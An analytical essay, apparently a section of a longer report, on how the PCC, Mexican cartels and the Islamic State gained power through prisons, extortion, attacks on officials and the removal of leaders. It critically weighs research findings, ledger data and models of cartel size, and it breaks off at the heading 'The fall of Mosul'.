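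The attacks eased after state officials met Marcola in prison. The government admitted the contact at the time, but Governor Cláudio Lembo denied making a deal, according to Notife's *OTROS 26 MUERTOS EN SAN PABLO*. Hisayasu (2015) later obtained the testimony of José Luiz Ramos Cavalcanti, a police official the government had chosen to attend the meeting. Cavalcanti said representatives of the state's leadership had made a deal with Marcola to stop the violence.

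There is good evidence that the meeting took place, but it is unclear what was agreed. Sporadic attacks continued until August, when kidnappers seized a Globo television journalist and freed him after the network broadcast a PCC statement. Any agreement in May was therefore either narrow or short-lived. Lessing and Denyer Willis infer from the relative calm after 2006 that the two sides had reached an unspoken accord, which may be a case of conditional repression. They think brief fighting in 2012 was probably a renegotiation.

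The PCC had forced a state government to talk, but it hadn't won any legal concessions. In 2007 Congress made it a crime for officials to let prisoners have phones and made people convicted of the most serious crimes wait longer for release. The PCC also didn't keep the police out of São Paulo's neighbourhoods. The best evidence that its power threatens the state is its control of prisons. Lessing and Denyer Willis say it controls more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state alone, which the authorities guard from the outside but don't fully govern.

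### What the seized records show

In 2012 police arrested a PCC bookkeeper and a member responsible for discipline, and seized their files. A state official later gave Denyer Willis a copy. The records cover about a year of the PCC's drug sales in most of São Paulo state outside the capital's metropolitan area.

The PCC supplied drugs on credit, and dealers paid after selling them. In five months it distributed 550 kilograms of crack and 90 of powder cocaine to about 500 dealers in 89 towns. It bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilo and charged dealers 8,500, so it would break even on crack if 23.5 percent of the debt went unpaid. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that 14 to 27 percent of the debt went unpaid, with most of their estimates below the break-even point.

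The operation's estimated profit was no more than about $1.8 million a year. After buying drugs, the PCC spent much of the remaining money, about $45,000 a month, on vans and buses that took prisoners' families to visit distant prisons. It also paid for funerals and once spent $500 on children's Easter eggs. Its leaders approved a plan to lend cash and guns to newly released members, but ruled out requests for machine guns to rob cars.

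Of the 203 punishments in the files, only one, an execution, was violent. The PCC suspended members for 15 days if they missed a payment and expelled them if they still didn't pay. Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that mild punishments worked because the PCC kept careful records and held hearings that members considered fair. Other criminals could look up a member's history, so even a short suspension hurt his reputation.

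The records are probably genuine, but they come from one region, and other files may have listed more violent punishments. Fear may also explain more of the obedience than the records suggest, because a dealer who cheated the PCC risked facing its members again in prison.

### Did the PCC reduce homicides?

São Paulo had almost 50 homicides per 100,000 people in 1999 and about 10 in 2013. In the early 2000s the PCC began to forbid killings in poor neighbourhoods unless its own tribunals, run largely by imprisoned members, had approved them. Residents who weren't criminals also took disputes to these tribunals. Many researchers believe this system saved lives, while state officials credit their own policies for the decline.

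Biderman and colleagues used calls to a crime hotline to date the PCC's arrival in each favela in the city, then compared favelas it had entered with those it hadn't. Violent crime fell by 11 percent where the PCC arrived, although they give 8 percent in their introduction. Property crime didn't change. They attribute the drop to monopoly, since dealers with a single wholesaler and a single source of protection have less to fight over. They also say the PCC stayed out of the crack trade, which doesn't fit the ledgers from the rest of the state, where crack brought in 92 percent of revenue.

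By contrast, Freire (2018), in *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil*, credits the state's policies for the drop in homicides. He compared São Paulo with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other places used to estimate what would have happened without those policies. The method can show that São Paulo did better than expected, but it can't easily separate the effect of the policies from that of the PCC's dominance, which also set the state apart.

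In *Peace Dividends*, Pantaleão (2025) objects that Freire dates the PCC's consolidation to 2006, although most of its spread through the favelas, where homicides fell fastest, took place between 2003 and 2006. He also rejects a comparison of municipalities that found no effect, because it measured the PCC's strength by the number of attacks in May 2006. The gang chose its targets strategically, so a town with few attacks could still be a stronghold. Pantaleão's own study links the PCC's arrival to 15.5 percent more formal jobs and 23.7 percent more businesses, which he attributes to safer streets. He concedes that better policing may have contributed to the fall in homicides.

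The PCC probably reduced violence, but a reduction of about a tenth can't explain most of an 80 percent fall that began before the group reached most favelas. However, the comparison between favelas could understate its effect, because peace in the prisons may have calmed feuds throughout the city, including in favelas the PCC hadn't yet entered.

### Cocaine exports

Brazil borders Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, the main coca-growing countries, and much of the cocaine from Bolivia travels through Paraguay. In June 2016 gunmen with a heavy machine gun killed Jorge Rafaat, the leading trafficker in the Paraguayan border town of Pedro Juan Caballero. Investigators widely blamed the PCC, which then became much stronger on the border and could buy cocaine closer to its source. Traffickers hide the drug in cargo at Santos, a port on the São Paulo coast that ships containers to Europe, where buyers,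 including the Calabrian mafia, pay many times the Bolivian price.

As the PCC expanded, it came into conflict with local gangs allied to the Comando Vermelho ("Red Command"), the older Rio de Janeiro group it had once taken as a model. The alliance between the PCC and the Comando Vermelho collapsed in 2016, and hundreds of people died in the prison massacres and street fighting that followed.

### Fuel, finance and Carbono Oculto

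On 28 August 2025, about 1,400 officials took part in raids on a fuel and money-laundering network that investigators linked to the PCC. They called the main operation Carbono Oculto ("Hidden Carbon"). According to ANFIP (2025), 42 of the targets were on Faria Lima, the avenue at the centre of São Paulo's financial district.

Investigators allege that the network diverted imported methanol to fuel stations, which sold adulterated fuel and evaded tax. Brasil Energia's *Feds target fuel mafia in major anti crime sweep* reports that about 1,000 stations handled 52 billion reais ($9.6 billion) between 2020 and 2024. About 140 other stations did no business but received invoices for more than 2 billion reais of fuel, probably to disguise illicit money. A financial technology company acted as a "parallel bank" and moved 46 billion reais, and investment funds helped hide who owned the assets. Financial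 technology companies had operated with little oversight. In February 2025 police had arrested one of their own officers, who owned a payment company that allegedly laundered PCC money, according to OCCRP's *Brazilian Cop-Turned-Banker Arrested in Major Money Laundering Bust* (2025).

Courts froze more than 1 billion reais and seized 192 properties and 21 funds, Correio Braziliense (2025) reported, but police arrested only six people. A follow-up operation in September targeted one of the network's main financial operators and a laundering scheme that used motels, property and franchises, according to the Tax Justice Network (2025).

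The 52 billion reais is turnover that includes ordinary fuel sales, and much of it may also have passed through the parallel bank, so neither figure measures the PCC's income. Small Wars Journal's *From Drug Trafficking to Faria Lima* (2025) describes the PCC as a corporate conglomerate, which may overstate how much the organisation itself owns. The fuel scheme targeted by the September operation had run for more than 20 years, and businessmen who launder money for PCC members may also work for other clients. In May 2026 investigators still only suspected BK, a payment company involved in the case, of links to the PCC, according to O Popular's *Caiado volta a cobrar acesso de estados aos dados do Coaf*.

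### The PCC in 2026

The PCC had about 29,000 initiated members in 2018. Estimates from 2023, still in use in 2026, put the number at 40,000, plus 60,000 people who work with the group. It has a presence in every Brazilian state and reportedly in every South American country, with smaller operations in Europe and Africa, although "presence" may mean only a few members or a business partner.

On 5 June 2026 the United States put the PCC and the Comando Vermelho on its list of foreign terrorist organisations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the decision against the Brazilian government's wishes, according to Jornal do Commercio's *EUA oficializam classificação de CV e PCC como organizações terroristas* (2026). The designation allows Washington to freeze assets and restrict travel, and Americans who deal with either group now risk terrorism penalties (Lopez, *US Warns Americans Over Ties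 to Brazil PCC and Comando Vermelho*, 2026). The sanctions could hurt members with money in banks and investment funds, but they do not address the prisons where the PCC recruits.

Brazil's foreign ministry told Congress that the terrorist designation created a risk of American military force in the country, according to *Itamaraty* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. Correio do Povo's *EUA descartam ações no Brasil após classificação de facções como terroristas* reported that US spokesperson Amanda Roberson ruled out action in Brazil and said the aim was to cut off the groups' money.

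## Mexican cartels after 2006

São Paulo's officials seem to have reached an understanding with the PCC after it attacked them. In Mexico, officials and drug traffickers cooperated for decades, and the worst violence came after their arrangements broke down.

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held Mexico's presidency for seven decades, until 2000. *Votes, Drugs, and Violence* (Trejo and Ley, 2020) argues that cartels can succeed only with informal protection from police, soldiers or other security agents, and that authoritarian governments often make this protection stable. PRI leaders needed these agents to repress opponents, so they let the agents profit from drugs to keep them loyal and discourage a coup, according to Democracy Paradox's *Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley on the Political Logic of Criminal Wars* (2021). During the 1970s, military units and the secret police ran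 drug operations while hunting left-wing guerrillas. They also helped bring the country's main traffickers together in the Guadalajara cartel. There was some violence, but the traffickers seldom fought one another or the state.

This protection depended on one party controlling appointments. In 1989 the PRI lost the governorship of Baja California, its first such defeat, and it lost several other states over the following years. The new governors removed senior and mid-level officials from state prosecutors' offices and the state police, so traffickers lost the people they had been paying. Most appointed their own loyalists and did little to reform the police. Traffickers could bribe the new officials too, but those officials might lose their posts after the next election.

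The cartels responded by hiring police officers and soldiers to form private militias. Once one cartel had a militia, its neighbours needed their own. The first major war between cartels broke out in Tijuana, Baja California, according to the introduction to *Votes, Drugs, and Violence*. The Gulf cartel, the last of the five largest to arm itself, recruited elite soldiers who became known as the Zetas.

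Trejo and Ley (2017), in *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?*, point out that these wars began when the federal government was not running a major campaign against drugs. A crackdown therefore cannot explain how they started. Growing cocaine traffic through Mexico probably gave the cartels more to fight over, but it would not explain why militias appeared in one state after another as the PRI lost power there.

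### The army deployment of December 2006

Felipe Calderón, of the conservative National Action Party, won the 2006 presidential election by 0.6 percentage points. His left-wing opponent, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, refused to concede. Calderón took office in December amid protests and rising cartel violence, and sent the army against the traffickers. The armed forces eventually fought 14 regional campaigns and concentrated on killing or capturing cartel leaders, which split the cartels into competing groups. In 2021 Trejo put the number of deaths since the deployment at close to 200,000, about as many as in Guatemala's 36-year civil war.

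The federal government helped some states more than others. In states governed by the PAN, federal and local officials met daily and planned together. In states governed by López Obrador's party, the PRD, federal forces arrived without consulting local officials, and the government publicly blamed the violence on local corruption. Violence rose more in PRD states than in PRI states. Calderón needed the PRI's votes in Congress. Chihuahua, a PRI state, received federal money for social programmes and policing after violence surged there in 2010.

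Trejo and Ley conclude that Calderón used the army for partisan ends, which he could do because nobody outside the presidency controlled it. (An American jury later found that his security minister, Genaro García Luna, had taken bribes from the Sinaloa cartel.) The contrast between PRD and PRI states supports their conclusion. But Michoacán and Guerrero, two of the worst-hit PRD states, also have Pacific ports and mountains that suit drug production, so federal neglect was not their only disadvantage.

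### Why cartels attacked mayors and candidates

Before 2006 the cartels rarely attacked politicians, since a bribe attracts much less attention than a murder. Between 2007 and 2012 they carried out 311 attacks on local officials and candidates, according to *Why Cartels Murder Mayors and Local Party Candidates* (Trejo and Ley, 2020). About half were murders, including those of 64 mayors. The rest were attempted murders, kidnappings and public threats.

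Trejo and Ley (2019) argue in *High-Profile Criminal Violence* that cartels attacked local officials to take over local governments, and chose places where the federal government was unlikely to defend them. Other common explanations are that cartels were retaliating against the government's offensive, punishing officials who protected a rival, or extorting money to pay for their wars. Trejo and Ley think these motives account for too few of the attacks.

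Chicago Policy Review's *Drug Cartels, Politics, and Violence in Mexico* summarises research which found that attacks were 4.3 to 4.8 times more likely where both the local and the state government opposed the president's party than in states his party governed. Even mayors from the president's party were at greater risk if an opposition governor ran their state. Attacks were at least 61 percent more likely during local election cycles, but attacks on federal politicians fell by 44 percent during federal ones. Each additional attack also made attacks in neighbouring municipalities 41 percent more likely the following year.

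The timing of the attacks counts against revenge and extortion as complete explanations, because a cartel that wanted either would have little reason to wait for a local election. The possibility that cartels were punishing officials who protected their rivals is harder to rule out. A rival might use an election to install a friendly mayor, so a cartel could kill a candidate to keep that rival out as well as to take the town itself. In both cases, the cartel would be using violence to decide who held office.

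Before Michoacán's 2011 elections, criminals murdered some candidates and frightened many others into withdrawing. They then demanded 10 to 20 percent of municipal budgets, took control of local police forces and placed their own people in posts that dealt with property tax and business. *Seizing Local Power* (Trejo and Ley 2020) describes similar takeovers of local government in Guerrero, based on interviews with former officials, business people and activists. In Baja California, where the federal government protected local politicians who belonged to its own party, the cartels failed to gain this control.

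Trejo and Ley also compared municipalities on either side of Michoacán's borders with Guerrero and with Guanajuato, a PAN state. Neighbouring towns are similar, so differences in attacks between them are more likely to reflect politics. But some killings probably had nothing to do with capturing office. A study discussed in Chicago Policy Review's *Why Are Mexican Political Candidates Getting Killed?* describes candidates' deaths in several states as "collateral damage" from existing violence. The study also found fewer such deaths where there were more police, which fits Trejo and Ley's argument that cartels chose unprotected targets.

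In parts of Michoacán and Guerrero, the cartels decided who could run for mayor and who controlled the police, though they had no interest in governing Mexico as a whole. This is enough to meet the test of control over public offices locally.

### From drug routes to local taxes

Extortion requires more control over a town than trafficking does. A trafficker can move cocaine through by paying a few officials to ignore it, but a gang that extorts businesses has to find out who earns money, return regularly to collect, punish people who refuse and keep other gangs from extorting the same businesses. The municipal tax office and the police can help with much of this, which is probably why cartels wanted to control both.

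Cartels competing for drug routes needed money to pay for their wars, so they moved into businesses other than drugs. In Michoacán they came to control much of the supply of avocados, limes and berries. Elsewhere they kidnapped people, smuggled migrants and stole fuel. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues cite an estimate by Pemex, the state oil company, that fuel theft cost it $1.6 billion a year.

Each business ties a cartel to particular places. *The Limits of Decapitation*, a commentary from the British security institute RUSI, describes fighting over the pipelines around the Salamanca refinery in Guanajuato and over smuggling routes in Chiapas, on the border with Guatemala. In Michoacán, cartels compete for farmland and for the port of Lázaro Cárdenas, which receives chemicals used to make fentanyl and methamphetamine. Local politicians can get in the way of such businesses. *Why are Mexican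 politicians being assassinated?*, a working paper on killings between 2000 and 2021, finds that candidates were more likely to be killed near pipelines that traffickers stole oil from.

### An equation for cartel size

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues based their estimates of cartel membership on an equation for the weekly change in the size of each of 150 cartels:

$$\dot{C}_i = \rho C_i - \eta \frac{C_i}{C} - \theta \sum_{j \neq i} C_i C_j S_{ij} - \omega C_i^2$$

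Here $C_i$ is the number of members in cartel $i$, and $C$ is the total for all cartels. The first term is recruitment, which is proportional to a cartel's size, so each cartel would grow exponentially if nothing held it back. The second term is arrests. The state arrests a fixed number of cartel members, $\eta$, or about 110 a week, divided among the cartels in proportion to their size. As the cartels grow, each member's risk of arrest falls.

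The third term, conflict, represents members killed in fighting between two cartels. These deaths are proportional to the product of the cartels' sizes, so if both double in size, four times as many members die. $S_{ij}$ is roughly the number of Mexican states in which the two cartels fight, divided by one plus the number of cartel $i$'s alliances, and $\theta$ sets how deadly the fighting is. The last term, saturation, represents members lost to infighting and dropping out, and matters mostly for large cartels.

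For a single cartel with no rivals, the equation becomes $\rho C - \eta - \omega C^2$. If the recruitment rate $\rho$ is below $2\sqrt{\eta\omega}$, the cartel shrinks at any size and arrests eventually eliminate it. Above that rate, its fate depends on how large it already is. A small cartel loses members faster than it can replace them. But once it passes

$$C = \frac{\rho - \sqrt{\rho^2 - 4\eta\omega}}{2\omega}$$

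it keeps growing until saturation stops it. A police force that could have destroyed the cartel early on can no longer do so. A recruitment rate 10 percent above the threshold would take 21 percent more arrests to offset, because the threshold rises only with the square root of arrests. These results depend on the number of arrests staying fixed, so a government that hired more police as a cartel grew could do better.

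The researchers chose the values that best matched recorded deaths, disappearances and imprisonments. They estimate that the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022. The net gain of roughly 7,000 members in 2021 comes from the same calculation. The researchers then projected the changes from 2022 to 2027 under different policies.

| Scenario | Weekly deaths of cartel members | Total members |
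|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | +40% | +26% |
| Arrests double | +8% | +6% |
| Recruitment halves | −25% | −11% |

In the model, doubling arrests would still leave more deaths than in 2022, but about 23 percent fewer than if nothing changed. The model includes little about how to halve recruitment, which could be much harder or more expensive than doubling arrests.

### How reliable the estimates are

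The estimates depend on the assumed share of cartel members among the dead, missing and imprisoned. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues tested other shares and got totals between 160,000 and 185,000 members, but they varied each count by only about a fifth. Their main assumption, that cartel members made up 10 percent of the dead and missing, implies that the cartels lost some 50,000 members this way in ten years. Trejo's total of nearly 200,000 deaths covers fifteen years and includes people outside the cartels, but it is so much higher that the true share could fall well outside the range Prieto-Curiel and colleagues tested.

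In *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, the mathematician Raúl Rojas (2023) raises a more basic problem by showing that the number of cartel members cannot be inferred from deaths and arrests. If 100,000 members recruit 1 percent of their number each year, they bring in as many people as 50,000 members who recruit 2 percent. He also objects that the model needs 22,350 values for hostility between pairs of cartels. The researchers calculated these from press reports of rivalries and alliances in 2020, then applied them to a decade in which alliances kept changing.

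Rojas is right that the total depends heavily on assumptions, and the sizes given for individual cartels are even less reliable. His criticism is less of a problem for the central point about recruitment. If the cartels really lost about 230 members a week to killings and arrests, they had to recruit at least that many to avoid shrinking, whatever their size. But this doesn't show that reducing recruitment is the "only way" to lower violence, as the paper's title claims. As Rojas notes, a government could reduce recruitment and arrest more people at the same time, and in the model this works better than either policy alone.

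Two later papers develop the model. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (Prieto-Curiel, 2025) simulates the lives of individual members and follows the men born in 1990. Of those who join a cartel, 41 percent die violently, 34 percent go to prison and 25 percent retire without being imprisoned. They are active for 46 percent of the years they could have spent in a cartel, and prison prevents only 9 percent. Doubling sentences would reduce the active share to 41 percent. If nobody rejoined a cartel after prison, it would fall to 36 percent.

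In the simulation, prisoners do nothing for their cartel, which may make prison look more effective than it is. The PCC's leaders, for example, have run their organization from prison. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that longer sentences deter people from joining, which may make those sentences look less effective than they are.

*Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025) undermines the "only way" claim, although it shares two authors with the original paper. It models how Mexico could divide its money between security and social programmes to fight its two largest cartels. Moving the security money to social programmes would cut recruitment by only about 6 percent and end arrests, leaving the country worse off. The best split of the existing budget would lower the total cost of cartels over 30 years by just 0.8 percent. To shrink the cartels substantially,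 the government would have to roughly triple social payments and immediately raise security spending to about seven times its current level, then to 16 times within a decade.

Both papers start from the disputed estimate of 175,000 members, so neither independently supports it. The budget figures also depend on guesses about how well each kind of spending works.

### The killing of El Mencho

The Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) is the largest cartel in these estimates, with about 18 percent of all members. It emerged from the older Milenio cartel and stayed united for fifteen years under Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho. The CJNG makes and sells synthetic drugs, moves cocaine from Colombia and Ecuador, steals fuel, mines illegally and smuggles migrants. RUSI considers it more dependent on force than rivals with deeper local roots.

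On 22 February 2026, the Mexican army tracked Oseguera to the town of Tapalpa, in Jalisco, with help from American intelligence. He was wounded and died in a helicopter on the way to hospital, according to *The death of “El Mencho” reshapes the Mexican security landscape* (Valdés and González, 2026). Within hours his followers were burning vehicles and attacking shops. The authorities recorded 252 road blockades in 20 of Mexico's 32 states (Janes, 2026), and the newspaper *La Jornada* counted 19 deaths. The cartel could disrupt much of the country at short notice, but it did not hold the roads it blocked.

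RUSI warned at the time that regional commanders had enough men and money to break away. By June the security minister, Omar García Harfuch, was saying that these commanders had helped prevent chaos, because each already had a clearly defined territory (El Punto Crítico's *Mantiene el CNG mandos regionales tras deceso de su líder* (2026)). In July the United States named Oseguera's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new leader. Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann (2026), in *US Names El Mencho's Successor*, doubted that he ran the whole organisation. The navy had already arrested one of the two men Washington identified as his deputies, according to Cuarto Poder's *Después de Nemesio, cómo quedó estructura de grupo criminal*.

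In October, a security council coordinated by the US State Department reported that the CJNG had avoided a major internal war. The council had found no large offensives or important territorial gains since February, which might mean that government operations had weakened the cartel. *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de ‘El Mencho’?* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026) adds that the group was still using drones to attack targets in Michoacán. The group also appeared to be supporting Los Chapitos, a faction of the Sinaloa cartel, against their rivals, although Harfuch had described Oseguera as the direct link between the two groups.

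Other observers see a stronger organisation. InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026), updated in October, says the cartel appears set to keep expanding. Alcántara Contreras's *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG* (2026) reports that in November it was seeking more influence in Guerrero through alliances with local groups. Forming alliances takes fewer resources than invading territory, so this could be a sign of either growth or weakness.

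### Does removing leaders work?

Governments have several reasons to pursue decapitation, which means killing or arresting a group's leaders. A leader may have contacts, knowledge or personal authority that nobody else can replace. Escobar's death ended an organisation that had already lost most of its other leaders. Cosa Nostra stopped its large-scale bombings within months of Riina's arrest, though his successor's choices and harsher prison conditions may have mattered more. Leaving a notorious leader alone also signals that some people are above the law.

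Critics of removing cartel leaders argue that the drug market survives them. RUSI argues that a removal starts a violent struggle over routes and territory, and that another group will fill any gap. The years after 2006 support this view, since Calderón's forces removed many leaders and the number of armed groups grew. But the cartels were already fighting each other, and the army was also fighting them in other ways, so it is difficult to say how much of the violence the removals caused.

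Prieto-Curiel and colleagues found that increasing saturation by 20 percent in their model reduced deaths by 5.4 percent, which they interpret as the effect of greater fragmentation. This result may not support breaking up cartels, because the saturation term removes people from the cartels, whereas in a real split many of them join a new group that fights the old one. Under the model's conflict term, two rivals of equal size kill more of each other's members than a large and a small one with the same combined membership, so splitting a cartel into equal halves could be the deadliest outcome.

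The CJNG has so far avoided such a split, probably because its regional bosses already had their own territory and income and could keep operating without orders from the top. That independence also limits what Oseguera's death could achieve, because the cartel kept its local businesses and the government still has to remove it from each place where it collects money. Nine months is too short to rule out a later breakup, since tensions within the Sinaloa cartel built up for years before its factions went to war in 2024.

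## The Islamic State's recovery, 2010 to 2014

The Islamic State recovered from far heavier losses among its leaders than the CJNG has suffered. It began as al-Qaeda in Iraq, which the Jordanian jihadist Abu Musab al-Zarqawi formed in 2004 to fight the American occupation and Iraq's Shia majority. An American airstrike killed Zarqawi in June 2006. That October the group, which by then dominated much of Sunni Arab Iraq, renamed itself the Islamic State of Iraq. By 2010 it had lost most of that territory. That spring it also lost 34 of its 42 top leaders, Knights reports in *ISIL's Political-Military Power in Iraq* (2014). Four years later it captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city.

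### How Sunnis turned against it

Other Sunnis dealt the group its first serious defeat. The group had murdered tribal leaders who resisted it and taken over black markets on which some tribes depended. In September 2006, seventeen sheikhs in the western province of Anbar formed an alliance against it, known as the Awakening, and worked with American troops in the city of Ramadi. Similar militias spread to other provinces (Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues, *Foundations of the Islamic State*, 2016). By the end of 2007, more than 91,000 Iraqis, mostly Sunnis, had joined an official programme for these militias.

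In 2007 the United States sent extra combat troops to Iraq, a deployment known as the surge, and ordered them to focus on protecting civilians. The surge probably helped the Awakening militias survive and spread, but it didn't start the Awakening, since violence in Anbar had begun to fall before the troops arrived. The Islamic State of Iraq, as the group was then called, retreated north to Mosul. In April 2010 it lost its two most senior men, Abu Umar al-Baghdadi and Abu Ayyub al-Masri, and Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi took over the following month.

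### What the captured documents show

Johnston and colleagues studied more than 140 of the group's internal documents, mostly from 2005 to 2010, that American and Iraqi forces had captured. The collection is incomplete, but it includes personnel lists, account books and records of 9,271 salary payments.

The group had divided Iraq into provinces and smaller sectors, and wanted each to have its own administrators, who would report on fighters, money and equipment. In 2008 about 30 percent of the sectors lacked the administrators it wanted. It still had experienced managers who could replace dead leaders, including Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A document seized in 2008 lists him, under an alias, as the group's top leader in Mosul.

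Fighters earned very little. Rules from Anbar set their basic pay at 60,000 dinars a month, or about $41, plus 30,000 for each dependant. In 2007, illiterate Iraqi men with jobs earned an average of 319,000 dinars a month. Members of the group in Anbar had been about 47 times as likely to die as men aged 18 to 48 in general, yet pay was no higher where fighting was worse. Johnston and colleagues think the low wages kept out opportunists and attracted people who believed in the cause.

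The group also promised to keep paying the families of members who died or went to prison. In the 21 documents that record members' status, 49 percent of payments were for the dead and detained. The promise was expensive, and the group missed or delayed payments when it was under pressure. But the promise gave prisoners and their families a reason to stay loyal.

### Extortion in Mosul

Accounts from the Mosul area record $4.8 million in revenue between late August 2008 and January 2009, or about $964,000 a month. The group had collected about $860,000 a month in Anbar at its height there, in the second half of 2006. Losing Anbar had therefore not ruined it financially, although the Mosul total includes a single $652,000 haul of loot.

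Oil and fuel supplied 39 percent of the Mosul revenue. The group resold hijacked fuel and ran filling stations, some probably fake, which let it claim fuel deliveries. Another 38 percent came from extorting contractors, who typically had to pay 10 to 20 percent of a project's value. A mobile phone company appears to have paid $200,000 a month to operate in the region. Members also got posts in local government and planned to skim 4.9 billion dinars (several million dollars) from one building project.

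Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that foreign governments or private donors mattered much to the group's finances in Anbar or Mosul. Like the FARC, it raised its money locally. One of its strategists had warned that foreign patrons infiltrated the groups they paid and imposed conditions on their leaders.

The organisation raised enough money to survive but not to become rich. In February 2010, shortly before it lost most of its leaders, its al-Jazirah sector near Mosul took in $328,100. Almost three-quarters of this was recorded as "economic security," which probably meant protection money. The sector spent mostly on pay and rent, and its spending exceeded its income by $34,300.

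### The campaign against the Awakening

The group began attacking Awakening leaders systematically in 2008, when it still seemed close to defeat. *The Islamic State and the Return of Revolutionary Warfare* (Whiteside, 2016) compares this campaign to the Viet Cong's murders of village chiefs in South Vietnam. Using Iraq Body Count, a database of deaths based on press and morgue reports, Whiteside counted 2,313 Awakening members killed between 2007 and 2013. He also examined the group's own claims in four places, including Jurf ah Sakhr, a Sunni farming district south of Baghdad.

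| Year | Awakening deaths in Iraq | Awakening deaths in Jurf | All deaths the group claimed in Jurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 149 | 1 | no data |
| 2008 | 677 | 5 | 6 |
| 2009 | 254 | 17 | 10 |
| 2010 | 262 | 14 | 24 |
| 2011 | 204 | 13 | 23 |
| 2012 | 221 | 4 | 41 |
| 2013 | 546 | 1 | 64 |

Jurf's Awakening militia had about 200 men. The Islamic State claimed 58 attacks on it, half of them close-range killings at night, and 23 of the targets were militia leaders or important sheikhs. By the end of 2011 the local commander had fled the country. Awakening deaths then fell, while attacks on soldiers and police rose sharply. Whiteside argues that the security forces could no longer operate effectively because they had lost the local people who identified insurgents for them.

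Besides murdering opponents, the group offered amnesty to Awakening members who repented. The head of its legal branch objected, left for Pakistan and complained to al-Qaeda's leaders. The group also set up an office to win over tribes. In 2009 an envoy called Abu Khaldun visited sheikhs south of Baghdad with gifts of robes and headdresses, and reported which of them would help to dismantle the local militias. He asked permission to act against one who had rejected him and was running for office on the prime minister's ticket. The group's propaganda tried to turn *Sahwa*, the Arabic word for "awakening," into a term of abuse, according to Whiteside's *Nine Bullets for the Traitors, One for the Enemy* (2018).

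The deaths recorded over seven years amount to less than 3 percent of the Awakening's roughly 90,000 members. The murders were therefore too few to have destroyed it by attrition, but they could have destroyed it by removing its leaders and frightening the other members.

The group may not have committed all of the killings of Awakening members. In Jurf and in Garma, a town near Fallujah, it claimed about as many as the press reported. In Baqubah, north-east of Baghdad, it claimed only 153 of the 312 reported. Some of that gap may be due to the 32 months of the group's reports from the area that Whiteside was missing, but he accepts that Shia militias may have killed some of the others.

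### Car bombs and prison breaks

In July 2012 Baghdadi announced a campaign, "Breaking the Walls," to free prisoners and recover lost territory. The group carried out 20 waves of car bombings, each hitting several cities at about the same time. Knights explains that Baghdadi's command chose the dates, and provincial commanders decided how much they could contribute. This let the group plan nationally without controlling every local cell.

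The Islamic State's fighters also attacked prisons. About a hundred inmates escaped from a prison in Tikrit in September 2012, and about 500 from Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, in July 2013. The escapees included experienced members who needed little training, and their return helped rebuild a group that mass arrests had weakened.

Car bombings rose from an average of 10 a month in 2010 to 71 in 2013, and suicide attacks from 6 to 43. At the end of July 2013 the group began a second campaign, "Soldiers' Harvest," against members of the security forces. It shot troops at checkpoints, put bombs under officers' vehicles and demolished soldiers' homes. It concentrated on Mosul and the surrounding province, where it also tried to cut the roads to Baghdad.

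### Syria and the Sunni protests

After civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, the group secretly sent fighters there under the name Jabhat al-Nusra. In April 2013 Baghdadi claimed authority over Syria as well as Iraq, and Nusra's leaders broke with him. Al-Qaeda disowned his organisation in February 2014.

Syria became a safe haven where the group could train units openly, give them combat experience and receive foreign volunteers, many of whom became suicide bombers. In early 2013, the group began moving trained fighters back to Iraq. They set up camps on the Iraqi side of the border and defended them with machine guns and anti-aircraft weapons, which deterred the Iraqi army's unarmoured helicopters.

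Many Iraqi Sunnis were by then protesting against the Shia-led government of Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, which they accused of unfairly arresting and excluding them. Dozens of people died when security forces stormed a protest camp at Hawija in April 2013. That December the government cleared the main camp in Ramadi, and within days it lost control of Fallujah. Johnston and colleagues report that the Islamic State expanded in Anbar with support from some of the tribal organisations that had fought it in 2006.

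### Did the recovery begin in Syria or Iraq?

A common explanation of the group's return is that it was beaten in Iraq, rebuilt itself in the Syrian war and then invaded Iraq with a small army, while Maliki's treatment of Sunnis won it supporters. Whiteside (2014), in *War, Interrupted, Part I*, accepts parts of this account but argues that the group had already been recovering inside Iraq by eliminating the Sunnis who had defeated it.

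The timing favours Whiteside's account of how the recovery began. More than 500 Awakening members died in 2009 and 2010, and in October 2010 the New York Times described Baqubah's Awakening as falling apart. The Islamic State's network in Mosul was even older. The war in Syria cannot explain these developments because it had not yet begun.

But Whiteside's evidence is weaker for the years just before Mosul fell. Awakening deaths were roughly level from 2009 to 2012 and more than doubled in 2013, when trained fighters were returning from Syria. In Garma, 31 of the 44 recorded deaths occurred in 2013, so it is hard to argue that the group had broken the militia there before it could draw on Syria. Knights attributes the increase in suicide attacks largely to foreigners attracted by the Syrian war. The group would probably have remained dangerous in Iraq without that war, but it is much less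 clear that it could have assembled a force able to take a large city.

Mosul does not fit either account well. It never had an Awakening to defeat, and only four Awakening members died there in seven years. Whiteside treats the city as an example of what happens without one. In late October and November 2011, the group claimed 73 attacks in Mosul, compared with 52 in Anbar and 20 in Diyala, the province around Baqubah. But Mosul was much bigger than any town in those provinces, so the comparison proves little by itself.

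Whiteside also rejects the claim that Maliki's government destroyed the Awakening. His figures suggest that the Islamic State committed many of the killings of Awakening members, but they don't measure the effect of arrests or distrust. The New York Times report he cites describes Baqubah's militiamen as caught between the insurgents and a government that sometimes detained them. A militiaman who expected no protection from Baghdad had more reason to accept the Islamic State's amnesty.

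### The fall of Mosul

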